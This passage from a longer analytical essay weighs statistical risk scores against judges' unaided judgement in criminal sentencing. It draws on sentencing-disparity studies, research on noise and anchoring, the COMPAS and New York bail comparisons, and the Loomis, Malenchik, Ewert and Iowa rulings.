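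The evidence offers at least a partial answer to Frankel. Once mitigation reached the judge, a given amount was associated with about the same reduction in sentence, regardless of the defendant's race or the party of the president who had appointed the judge. The sample is small, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Hispanic defendants also received longer sentences than white defendants with the same amount of mitigation, and Black defendants probably did too. But much of the inequality that Meixner found in mitigation itself arose earlier, because not all defendants had the chance to assemble a life story.

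Pre-sentence reports can be thin as well. In England and Wales, many are short documents that a probation officer writes on the day of the hearing, or reports that the officer delivers aloud in court. John Rosecrance, a sociologist who had worked as a probation officer, interviewed officers for his 1988 article *Maintaining the Myth of Individualized Justice*. He concluded that they usually sorted a case by the current offence and the prior record, then gathered the rest of the material, including the details of the person's life, to fit. The offence and the record also dominate most risk scores.

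Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, which complicate matters further when the lawyers have already agreed on the sentence. Meixner quotes the law professors Jeffrey Bellin and Jenia Turner, who argue that judges can still influence the sentence substantially in most plea-bargained cases. Pleas also make the report and the hearing more important, because a judge who might have watched the defendant for days at trial may instead learn about them almost entirely from a written report and a short hearing.

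So the objection is strong against any claim that courts already sentence by knowledge of the person, but weaker against the claim that they should. Meixner proposes easier visits, calls and access to records for defendants in jail, better training for appointed lawyers, and more specialists who investigate clients' lives. These all cost money, while a score that a clerk can add up in minutes costs very little by comparison. Pennsylvania's risk score was supposed to prompt judges to order more reports, but according to Pruss the state gave its county probation departments, which had already complained of being overwhelmed, no extra resources to write them.

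## The case for statistical prediction over unaided judgement

Judges predict reoffending with or without a risk score. They make a forecast when they suspend a prison term because the offender seems to have settled down, or add a year to protect the public. Supporters of statistical prediction, many of them psychologists and economists, think judges make these forecasts inconsistently and often wrongly. They also think that being assessed in person doesn't help an offender if the judge misunderstands him. For example, a judge might mistake a young man's nerves for indifference and keep him in prison two years longer than necessary.

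Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, points out that without statistical evidence judges still generalise, relying on their own assumptions about people like the defendant. One natural assumption, that someone who has just committed a violent crime will probably commit another, is usually false. Writers who favour statistical prediction compare scores with the judges courts actually have, so their case starts with how much those judges disagree.

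### Fifty judges and the same files

Marvin Frankel, who had complained about his colleagues' power over offenders, helped to organise a test of how evenly they used it. In the spring of 1974, the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont received up to thirty pre-sentence reports each, five a week for six weeks, and wrote down the sentences they would impose. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, analysed the replies of the 50 judges. Twenty of the reports came from ordinary cases in the same courts, with names and places changed, and no judge got a case that he had handled in real life. Five of the twenty show the spread:

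| Offence | Most severe sentence | Middle sentence | Least severe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years in prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years in prison | 3 years in prison | 4 years' probation |
| Income tax offence | 3 years in prison, $5,000 fine | 1 year in prison, $5,000 fine | 3 months in prison, $5,000 fine |
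| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison at all. The disagreement remained in 12 cases after setting aside the five harshest and five most lenient judges in each, so a few unusually harsh or lenient judges don't explain it. Long experience on the bench made no visible difference. Judges in one New York district regularly discussed their cases with two colleagues before passing sentence, but they still disagreed widely when they sentenced alone for the experiment.

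The judges never met these offenders, and nobody went to prison as a result of what they wrote. Partridge and Eldridge accepted that the lack of real consequences might have exaggerated the disagreement a little. They doubted that meeting the offenders would have reduced it, since a good impression would probably have lowered all the sentences in a case instead of narrowing the gap between harsh and lenient judges. They did not test this, but the judges did have a probation officer's written account of each person and still disagreed.

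The federal guidelines of 1987 were largely a response to findings like these. Some of the disagreement between judges returned once the guidelines became advisory in 2005. In 2014 the law professor and economist Crystal Yang used records of almost 400,000 federal defendants to estimate that differences between judges had roughly doubled since the change. She traced part of the difference to prosecutors, who seemed to bring charges with mandatory minimum terms more readily before some judges than others.

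### Noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the law professor Cass Sunstein made sentencing a leading example in their book *Noise* (2021). They distinguish *noise*, variation in decisions that ought to be the same, from bias, an average error in one direction. Sentencing is biased if every judge gives two years too many, and noisy if half give two years too many and half two years too few. In the noisy case the average sentence is right, but the errors don't cancel out, because each offender serves only his own sentence.

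They divide noise into parts. *Level noise* is the difference between judges who are harsh on average and judges who are lenient on average. *Pattern noise* is what remains, such as one judge's special severity towards tax cheats or softness towards young mothers. It includes *occasion noise*, which comes from passing things like mood. The parts combine as squares:

(total noise)² = (level noise)² + (pattern noise)²

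Their figures come from a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average prison term was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. Level noise and pattern noise each had a standard deviation of about 2.4 years, for a combined standard deviation of about 3.4 years. So replacing the harshest and most lenient judges would have left much of the disparity in place. Replacing them would have helped even less in the 1974 experiment, because almost every judge there was severe in some cases and lenient in others.

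Some pattern noise may be considered moral judgement. A judge who treats tax fraud as seriously as burglary may have good reasons and apply them carefully in each case. But the offender was assigned to her by a clerk's rota, which could as easily have sent him to a judge with good reasons for the opposite view.

The same recorded facts always produce the same risk score, so a score removes noise from the forecast, but not from the choice of sentence. Two judges who both learn that an offender has a 50% chance of reoffending may still disagree about how many years in prison that justifies.

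### Dice and lunch breaks

Some experiments suggest that irrelevant things can influence a sentence. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even if it carries no information. In a 2006 study, the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, to set the prosecutor's demand in months. Those who rolled a 3 gave sentences of about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 gave about eight.

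This was a small experiment on paper, with nothing at stake. The criminologist Shawn Bushway and colleagues studied real Maryland cases in which an error on the guidelines worksheet gave the judge the wrong recommended range. Sentences tended to follow the mistaken range. Anchoring is a better argument for making sure that any number a judge sees is sound than for using risk scores, because a judge whom a roll of the dice can sway may also give too much weight to a score.

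The "hungry judge" finding is more famous but less secure. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 parole board rulings by eight Israeli judges. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session. The rate then fell almost to zero, and returned to about 65% after the judges ate.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon objected that the cases in Danziger's study did not come up in random order. The boards tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before a break, and those without lawyers, who lost more often, usually went last. Danziger's team replied that the pattern held after they accounted for lawyers. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that much of the fall in favourable rulings before a break could arise without hunger. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just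 before lunch would leave mostly quick refusals for the end. Case order did predict the outcome in these data, but the effect of hunger or tiredness is probably far smaller than the original graph implied, and nobody has isolated it. The finding also concerns parole, not sentencing.

Smaller effects of the same kind as the hungry judge effect seem more robust. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that judges sometimes alternate between decisions more than they should, as if several similar rulings in a row meant a different one was due. The case for statistical prediction would be only slightly weaker without the hungry judge effect.

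### Experts and formulas

Inconsistent judges might still forecast well on average. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of using information about a person to make a forecast. An expert can read the file, perhaps interview the person, and form an opinion, or someone can combine the facts by a fixed rule, as a risk assessment instrument does. Meehl collected about twenty studies that had tried both, on outcomes including success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending. The rule did at least as well as the expert in all but perhaps one of them.

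Meehl, a practising therapist, thought experts had some use. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But Meehl worried that experts far too often think they have found such an exception.

Later researchers pooled many more studies. William Grove and colleagues (2000) examined 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found the fixed rule clearly better in 63, the expert clearly better in 8, and little difference in the other 65. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) report that another meta-analysis, covering 41 studies, found statistical methods "clearly superior" for predicting violence and other crime. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, the most directly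 relevant meta-analysis, pooled 31 studies and 45,673 judgements of the risk of offending. It found that total scores from risk tools predicted both violent offending and offending in general significantly better than unstructured judgement did.

Studies comparing statistical rules with experts often find that the two predict about equally well, and the rules' average advantage is modest. But a rule is also quicker and cheaper to use than an expert, so equal accuracy may be enough to recommend it. The most likely reason rules do well is that they weigh the same facts the same way every time. An expert may give heavy weight to one offender's drinking and hardly notice the same problem in another case a few days later. This inconsistency also explains why a simple formula imitating an expert's own habits could predict better than the expert, as psychologists found in the 1970s.

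### Why lay people once matched COMPAS

In 2018 a study by the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid seemed to overturn the case for statistical prediction. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants, who needed no legal training, guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, the commercial instrument. The small difference raised doubts about how much COMPAS was helping courts.

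Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and changed three things. Dressel and Farid had told participants after every guess whether they were right, so the new experiment gave this feedback to only some of them. It added predictions of rarer outcomes, such as arrest for a violent crime. And for two further groups of offenders it offered longer descriptions, with ten more facts about matters like work, drinking and friends. On the Florida defendants, the share of correct predictions was as follows:

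| | People given feedback | People given none | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | 64% | 62% | 65% |
| New arrest for violence (11% of defendants) | 83% | 60% | 89% |

The top row reproduces the original result. People without feedback did nearly as well as those with it, so feedback can't fully explain that result, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute it to feedback. The arrest rate also mattered. People in these experiments tended to expect too much crime, which has little effect on accuracy when about half the defendants are arrested again. When only 11% were arrested for violence, the same tendency made their predictions far less accurate, even though the researchers had told everyone the true rate. Feedback then helped a great deal, because people learned to predict an arrest less often.

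So few people were arrested for violence that COMPAS could have been right about 89% of the time by predicting no such arrests, so a better test is how well a method ranks offenders by risk. In one group of people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison, participants read the longer descriptions and got no feedback. The half they rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 74% for the established instrument and 80% for a model the researchers fitted. The extra detail in the longer descriptions improved the model but gave people almost no help, although it did not confuse them.

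A sentencing judge's task is closer to the harder version. Her file is long, much of it has no bearing on risk, and she seldom learns what became of the people she sentenced. But she has far more experience than an online volunteer, and these experiments didn't test judges. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could ask judges to write down their forecasts and later tell them how often they were right. They think this would correct a tendency to predict too much crime, though it might not help judges tell which offenders are more likely to reoffend.

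### Half a million bail decisions

The most careful comparison with real judges comes from bail decisions, where the judge's task is narrower than at sentencing. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017 working paper, published in final form in 2018) examined arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

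The researchers used about 444,000 cases to train an algorithm to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and past record. On about 111,000 other cases, its AUC was about 0.71, roughly that of an ordinary risk score. Even so, it identified defendants whom judges seemed to have misjudged. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court.

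This doesn't show that the algorithm would have done better overall, because nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Suppose judges jail every defendant who has told the police that he is about to leave the country. The records do not mention the remark, and none of the released defendants made it. An algorithm that learns only from released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones. The same problem affects every comparison at sentencing, since a person in prison has little chance to reoffend outside it. Kleinberg and colleagues complain that researchers in the tradition Meehl started largely ignored this problem.

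To get around the problem, the researchers used differences between judges. A defendant's judge depended mostly on who was working that day, so harsh and lenient judges saw similar mixes of defendants. The researchers sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The strictest group jailed about 39% of defendants, more than twice the 17% jailed by the most lenient group.

They then took only the people whom the most lenient judges had released. The outcomes for all of these people were known. The algorithm's task was to choose which of them to jail as well, until it was jailing as many people as the stricter judges did. Since it only ever jailed people and never released anyone, there was no need to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. Here are the results for the second most lenient group, measured against the most lenient:

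| Who chose the additional people to jail | Additional defendants jailed, per 100 | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 6.6 | 9.9% |
| The algorithm, jailing as many | 6.6 | 20.1% |
| The algorithm, aiming for the same fall | 2.8 | 9.9% |

The stricter judges could have drawn all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group. The method would be misleading if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger that the records miss. However, the researchers found that the people those judges released behaved no better than similar people released by stricter judges.

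The headline figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision, including releasing people whom judges had jailed. It could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about 42% without more missed court dates. The researchers had to assume that the newly released would behave like similar people whom judges had let go. They also tested the worst possible assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The reductions were then smaller but still large, at roughly 14% and 18% respectively.

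They also trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions, using data on which kinds of defendant judges tended to release but not on who came back to court. Jailing people in the order given by this model would have cut missed court dates by 13.4% in the comparison above, against the judges' own 9.9%. So when judges departed from their usual practice, perhaps because of the defendant's manner or their own mood, their decisions got worse on average.

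These are averages, and some judges may do much better; a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a minority of bail judges who improved on an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ashesh Rambachan, reanalysing the New York data with weaker assumptions, estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in prediction. Replacing judges with an algorithm where they made such mistakes clearly helped, but replacing them everywhere had mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite research in which the widely used Public Safety Assessment made more errors than judges acting alone. The New York results therefore show what a well-built algorithm could achieve if judges followed it, but the scores now in use may not achieve it.

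### What if judges wanted something else?

An algorithm can easily seem to outperform a judge when the comparison leaves out something the judge cared about, a problem economists call *omitted payoff bias*. If a New York judge released a risky defendant because the woman had a baby at home, the simulation would count the release as a prediction error, though it may have been a deliberate kindness.

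Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly to limit this problem, and they tested whether judges were pursuing several other aims. The algorithm's choices would also have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13%, although nobody had trained it to predict them. This counts against the explanation that judges cared more about violence than about missed court dates. The researchers had no data on defendants' families or jobs, so they looked to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those eight judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines, and the researchers reason that judges who were already getting what they wanted would have ignored them. This is their weakest reply, because a judge may follow a guideline simply to avoid blame.

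The objection is much stronger at sentencing, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept it. A sentence depends on retribution, deterrence and remorse, none of which their data measure. They call it foolish to conclude that an algorithm could improve sentencing merely because it predicts reoffending. When judges in Virginia spare young offenders whom the instrument rates as risky, for instance, the judges may understand the risk but think that youth deserves leniency.

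There has been one attempt to simulate sentencing itself. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the instrument's advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. The estimate assumes that imprisoned offenders would have behaved like released ones with the same score, so it still has the problem addressed in the New York study. Whether the change would be an improvement depends on how much extra crime is acceptable in exchange for shorter sentences, which prediction can't settle.

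Supporters of statistical prediction can still make a narrower claim that the objection doesn't answer. A judge who adds a year to a sentence because the offender is dangerous is relying on a factual belief about him. If that belief is wrong, the extra year serves no purpose, even if the rest of the sentence does.

### Could scores make sentencing fairer?

Slobogin, a law professor, argued in his book *Just Algorithms* (2021) that good instruments could reduce imprisonment by identifying offenders who don't need to be locked up. But in his 2026 article, he would admit evidence of risk only if it answers the legal question in the case and is based on data from people similar to the defendant. He also wants an independent body to check each method and recheck it over time. He criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court for allowing COMPAS at sentencing before anyone had validated it on the state's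 population, and for letting its owner keep details secret. His rules would probably exclude some of the scores that American judges now receive. Pennsylvania's, for example, predicts reconviction for almost any crime over three years, which is weak evidence of whether someone will be violent in the next six months.

Slobogin also answers critics who object that risk is uncertain while guilt is proven. By the time of sentencing, the dispute about blame concerns finer questions than guilt, such as how far a brutal childhood limited a man's choices. Slobogin sees no reason to think that judges answer these questions more accurately than they estimate risk, and nobody can check their answers, because desert has no later outcome to measure. This is a fair reply to anyone who trusts judges on blame and distrusts all forecasts. It doesn't show that forecasts should replace judgements of blame,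 since blame can be the right thing to assess even if it is hard to assess accurately.

The New York study is somewhat reassuring about unequal treatment, the more common worry about fairness. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those jailed by judges, and the algorithm would have raised this slightly, to 90.1%. When Kleinberg and colleagues required it to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, almost all of the gain remained. They could also reduce the Black and Hispanic share of those jailed and still have fewer missed court dates than under the judges. A court could not be sure that all its judges would carry out the same instruction. But somebody has to decide to impose the limit on the algorithm, and the records it learns from may already reflect unequal policing.

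The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that critics should hold algorithms to the same standard as existing courts, whose decisions can also be biased and hard to explain. His *Predicting Proportionality* (2018) argues for using statistics on the part of a sentence that has nothing to do with risk. A model trained on past sentences could estimate what judges as a whole would impose in a similar case. A judge about to impose 20 years for the extortion in the 1974 experiment would learn that her colleagues' median sentence was 10. The New York findings lend this idea some support, because a model of the judges' habits outperformed the judges. But such a model can only correct for disagreement among judges. If most judges in a state punish Black offenders too harshly, its estimates will encourage the few who don't to do the same.

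## The case for treating the score as one factor among several

Most appeal courts that have ruled on risk scores let the judge see the score, as long as it doesn't decide the sentence and she also weighs the offence, the record and whatever else she has learned about the offender. The argument for this is that a judge will forecast reoffending anyway, so she should have the score, but blame, mercy and treatment matter too, so she shouldn't rely on the score alone.

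### Eric Loomis's three bars

The fullest statement of this position is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with recklessly endangering safety, two firearms offences, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Loomis said that he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing and to taking the car, which together carried a maximum of 17½ years. Under the plea agreement, the prosecutors dropped the other charges but had them "read in", which lets a Wisconsin judge consider them when sentencing for the remaining two.

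Judge Scott Horne ordered a pre-sentence report, which came with a COMPAS report attached. The COMPAS report gave scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial, general and violent recidivism risk, and all three were high. In the pre-sentence report, the state's Department of Corrections cautioned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor still argued that the high scores were relevant to the sentence.

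Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his history under supervision, and the risk assessment tools, which in his view suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

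Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment and that a court using it might greatly overestimate a person's risk. Horne denied the request, saying that he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

### A sentence for a group?

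On appeal, Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because he could not check the score's accuracy, it treated him as a member of a group, and it took account of his gender.

Loomis objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not disclose how it weighted the answers. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 answers listed in it, which included 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. But checking the answers can't reveal a mistake in the formula, such as giving too much weight to a twelfth arrest. The outside studies that the court collected had mixed results. New York had found the recidivism scale satisfactory. California commissioned a review in 2007 that found no sound evidence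 for COMPAS, then a study in 2010 that found the general scale met the conventional standard and the violence scale did not.

Both sides accepted that men reoffend more than women on average, but they disagreed about how COMPAS used this fact. The court held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate for everyone, and that Loomis hadn't shown that Horne relied on it. Loomis had not brought a claim under the equal protection clause, so the decision leaves that challenge open. The US Supreme Court has used the clause to strike down a law based on accurate generalisations about young men.

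The argument about group data bears most directly on what a judge should know about an offender. In *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), contended that Horne had sentenced his client as part of "a hypothetical risk group", using generalisations about other people. He quoted Northpointe's own user guide, which states that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level". Proof that COMPAS was accurate would not have answered his objection. He pointed out that race might also predict reoffending, yet no court may sentence on that basis. The State had argued that a fair score must compare men with men, and Rosenberg took this as an admission that the sentence depended on a group.

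He also relied on Thompson's evidence that a court could easily be "swayed by the ink at the top of the COMPAS report". The chart's bars might then overshadow what was particular to the defendant.

The court conceded much of this. It accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals, just as a car insurer's tables do for drivers. It also cited a Department of Corrections example in which an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. The court wrote that a defendant could challenge a sentence as not individualised if such a score were the determinative factor.

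But Horne had other factors to consider, and the court thought that adding a score to them gives the judge more information and so helps to individualise the sentence. In an earlier case, it had warned against conclusions about human nature that merely "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". The Department of Corrections expects its own staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, where something about the person doesn't fit the result, and the court expected judges to use the same discretion.

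Treating the score as one factor makes the judge responsible for fitting the sentence to the offender. This works well only if she asks how closely he resembles the group on which the score is based, rather than accepting a "high" rating without further inquiry.

### What Wisconsin allowed

The court let judges use a COMPAS score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help decide whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set conditions such as drug testing or electronic monitoring. It barred them from using a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score may not determine the decision about community supervision, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

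These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who keeps a burglar out of prison because of a low score has used the score to decide whether to imprison him. Horne cited the risk tools when he ruled out probation, and the alternative was prison. The rules would be consistent if a score could only help the offender, but under the court's decision a high score can still count against someone who hopes to serve his sentence in the community.

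The court also required a written notice in every pre-sentence report that includes a COMPAS score. Besides the limits on use, the notice has to give the judge five warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weights the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot pick out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
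- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- The company developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the warnings as research appeared. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how much. A judge who learns that scores may run high for minority offenders still can't tell whether a Black defendant's score of 8 should be a 7 or a 4.

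Loomis lost. Horne, the sentencing judge, had not seen the warnings the court had just written, but the justices concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg, had told them that the State no longer disputed Horne's reliance on it. Rosenberg had also acknowledged at the hearing that he would not be challenging the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2017.

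### Considering and relying

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. According to the dictionary definitions she looked up, relying on something means depending on it or placing full confidence in it, while considering it means observing, contemplating or weighing it. In her view, a judge may consider a COMPAS score but violates due process by relying on one for the sentence.

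The distinction between considering a score and relying on it is hard to apply. Roggensack's definition of considering includes weighing, and anything a judge weighs can change the sentence. Her extremes are easy to tell apart, since a judge who reads out the score and stops has relied on it, while a judge who notes it and sets it aside has not. Most judges will fall somewhere between, where the difference may exist only in the judge's mind.

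Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required any judge who considers a score to explain on the record the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses in the case at hand, so that an appeal court could read the explanation. She acknowledged that this might be difficult. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers, and the court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. If a state's highest court couldn't find out how the tool worked, a trial judge with a dozen sentencings that day is unlikely to do better. Judges might also repeat a stock paragraph. Still, her proposal is easier to enforce than Roggensack's, because a transcript shows whether a judge gave an explanation but usually doesn't show whether the judge was too confident in the score.

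### Indiana's warmer welcome

The Indiana Supreme Court had reached a similar position six years earlier, with far fewer misgivings, in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). The defendant had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. His score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a version of the Canadian questionnaire, put him in the high-risk band. The trial judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

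The Indiana Supreme Court told judges that they should consider risk scores if possible, disagreeing with the state's Court of Appeals, which had written two years earlier that such scores undercut a judge's duty to craft an individualised sentence. Its main restriction was that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, so it can't in itself be a reason for a longer or shorter term. The probation officer who fills in the questionnaire has to judge such things as how much an offender's family life or attitude needs to improve, and a judge who hears the evidence may see them differently. The manual also states that the questionnaire was not designed to help establish a just penalty.

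The restriction protects judges who ignore a score as well as defendants with a bad one. Case Clips (2010), a bulletin of the Indiana courts, reports a companion case in which the trial judge had disregarded the defendant's score and the Supreme Court found no error.

Indiana judges may use scores to decide how an offender serves a sentence but not its overall length. That distinction works well for choosing between a drug programme and weekly meetings with a probation officer. But the court also let scores inform the decision to suspend all or part of a sentence. A three-year sentence is the same length whether or not it is suspended, so a score can influence whether an offender goes to prison without changing the length of the sentence.

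### Scores that only help

Another way to limit a score is to let it reduce a sentence but not increase it, as the Model Penal Code's provision on unusually low-risk offenders does. *Assessing Risk* quotes the provision as saying that the judge "shall have discretion" to give these offenders a lighter sentence where it is reasonably feasible to identify them accurately.

According to *Assessing Risk*, 12% of the drug offenders whom Virginia's revised instrument labelled low-risk had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 44% of other drug offenders. For property offenders, the figures were 19% and 38%. The low-risk label is informative, but nearly a fifth of the property offenders who received it were convicted of another felony in that period.

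The case for this design rests on whom mistakes harm. When an instrument wrongly labels a man dangerous, he may spend extra years in prison, and nobody will learn that the label was wrong. When it wrongly labels him safe, the public suffers the harm, but nobody has been punished beyond the ordinary sentence for the crime. That fits Morris's theory, in which desert sets the upper limit on punishment.

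The code doesn't remove every complaint. An offender who just misses the cut-off may go to prison while an older man who committed the same crime stays out because of his age. The ordinary sentence can also look like a penalty for failing to be low-risk, particularly if legislators set it high because they expect the instrument to spare some people. Even so, the code avoids the trouble Wisconsin ran into over prison and probation, because it openly allows the score to change the outcome and specifies in which direction.

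### Whose job is it to check the tool?

Wisconsin let judges see a score that nobody had validated on the state's own offenders, and relied on warnings to limit its influence. Canada's highest court was stricter about a similar gap in the evidence, but its case concerned prison decisions rather than sentencing.

Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken a statute requiring it to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. The service had known since 2000 of concerns about using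 the tools on Indigenous offenders and had done no research to resolve them.

Ewert had not proved that the tools were wrong about him. His own expert thought some cultural bias was likely but could not say whether it was trivial or intolerable. The court therefore rejected his constitutional claims. It declared that the service had broken the law, but this did not reverse any decision about him. Two judges dissented in part. They thought the law required the service to keep accurate records of the scores, but not to test the tools.

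Ewert's scores were also only one factor in the decisions about his security level, parole and requests for escorted leave, but the majority did not accept that as an excuse for failing to check them. Earlier in the same litigation, the trial judge in the Federal Court's *Ewert v. Canada (Attorney General) et al* (2015) had warned that a score sticks with an offender "like a branding", a phrase later courts have quoted. Even if nobody treats the score as decisive, one official after another gives it a little weight, and the effect adds up over 30 years.

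In Iowa, by contrast, the burden of checking falls on the defendant. The state's Court of Appeals once resisted scores at sentencing, and one of its judges objected to bare conclusions being "mounted on spikes and paraded around our courtrooms". The state's Supreme Court overturned the Court of Appeals' decision in 2018, holding that using the state's risk tool at sentencing had not violated the defendant's due process rights (*State v. Guise*, Justia).

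In *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024), the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously upheld a sentence in which a risk assessment was only a minor factor. Demetrias Martin had a 25-year sentence for robbery, and the judge had to decide the minimum share he must serve, from 50% to 70%, a range of five years. A statute required her to consider a "validated risk assessment". The report rated his risk of violence as high but didn't show how the tool had produced that rating. His lawyer objected that he had no way to respond. The judge said she could give the assessment only minimal weight because she didn't know what it was based on either, and she chose 70% mainly because of the harm to the victim and the community. The Supreme Court held that Martin should have produced evidence of "some actual unsoundness" in the tool, perhaps by calling the report's author to testify.

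A defendant who calls the person who wrote the report to testify could find that the witness knows no more than he does about how COMPAS weights its questions. Rosenberg quoted a Wisconsin manual for corrections staff, which states that their training does not cover this weighting and that they can testify only about what they know.

More recent Iowa rulings have mostly followed the same course. In March 2025 the Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld the sentence of Ryan Allen, whose assessment counted his unemployment before prison although he now had a job there. The appeals court noted that the sentencing court had at first been "uncertain as to the meaning" of the assessment and needed an explanation. A month earlier, the same court sent *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025) back for resentencing, after the defendant argued that his judge had not recognised that considering the risk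 information was optional.

### What would show that a score decided the case?

Suppose a judge grants probation to anyone whose chance of reoffending she estimates at below 40%. From the file alone, she would put a certain offender's chance at 35%. Then she sees his high risk score, raises her estimate to 45% and sends him to prison. She would have granted him probation without the score, even though it was not her only reason for sending him to prison and may not have been her main one, since his record accounted for most of her estimate.

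The score was "determinative" here if the test is whether the sentence would have been different without it, but not if the test is whether the judge had other reasons that could support the sentence, since the offender's record could also have justified prison. Wisconsin's requirement of independent support is closer to the second, more lenient test, while Horne's assurance that the sentence would have been the same addresses the first. Always insisting on the stricter test would make scores almost useless, since courts could use them only where they made no difference. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* argues that, when the algorithm is secret, due process shouldn't depend on whether the score was determinative.

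It is also hard to prove that a score did not change a sentence. In Loomis, the main evidence was Judge Horne's own statement, made after the defendant had challenged his sentence, that he would have imposed the same one without the score. This may well have been true, since Loomis had a long record and Horne believed that he had taken part in a shooting. But few people can say reliably what they would have decided without information they have already seen. Horne also said that the score "reinforced" his other reasons. COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, which he had already counted, so a judge who treats the score as independent support may be counting the same record twice.

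Other judges' words can be even harder to interpret. In Malenchik, the transcript lacked punctuation at the crucial point, so the justices couldn't tell whether the trial judge had said the risk was "quite high according to" the tools or that, according to the tools, there were several things to work on.

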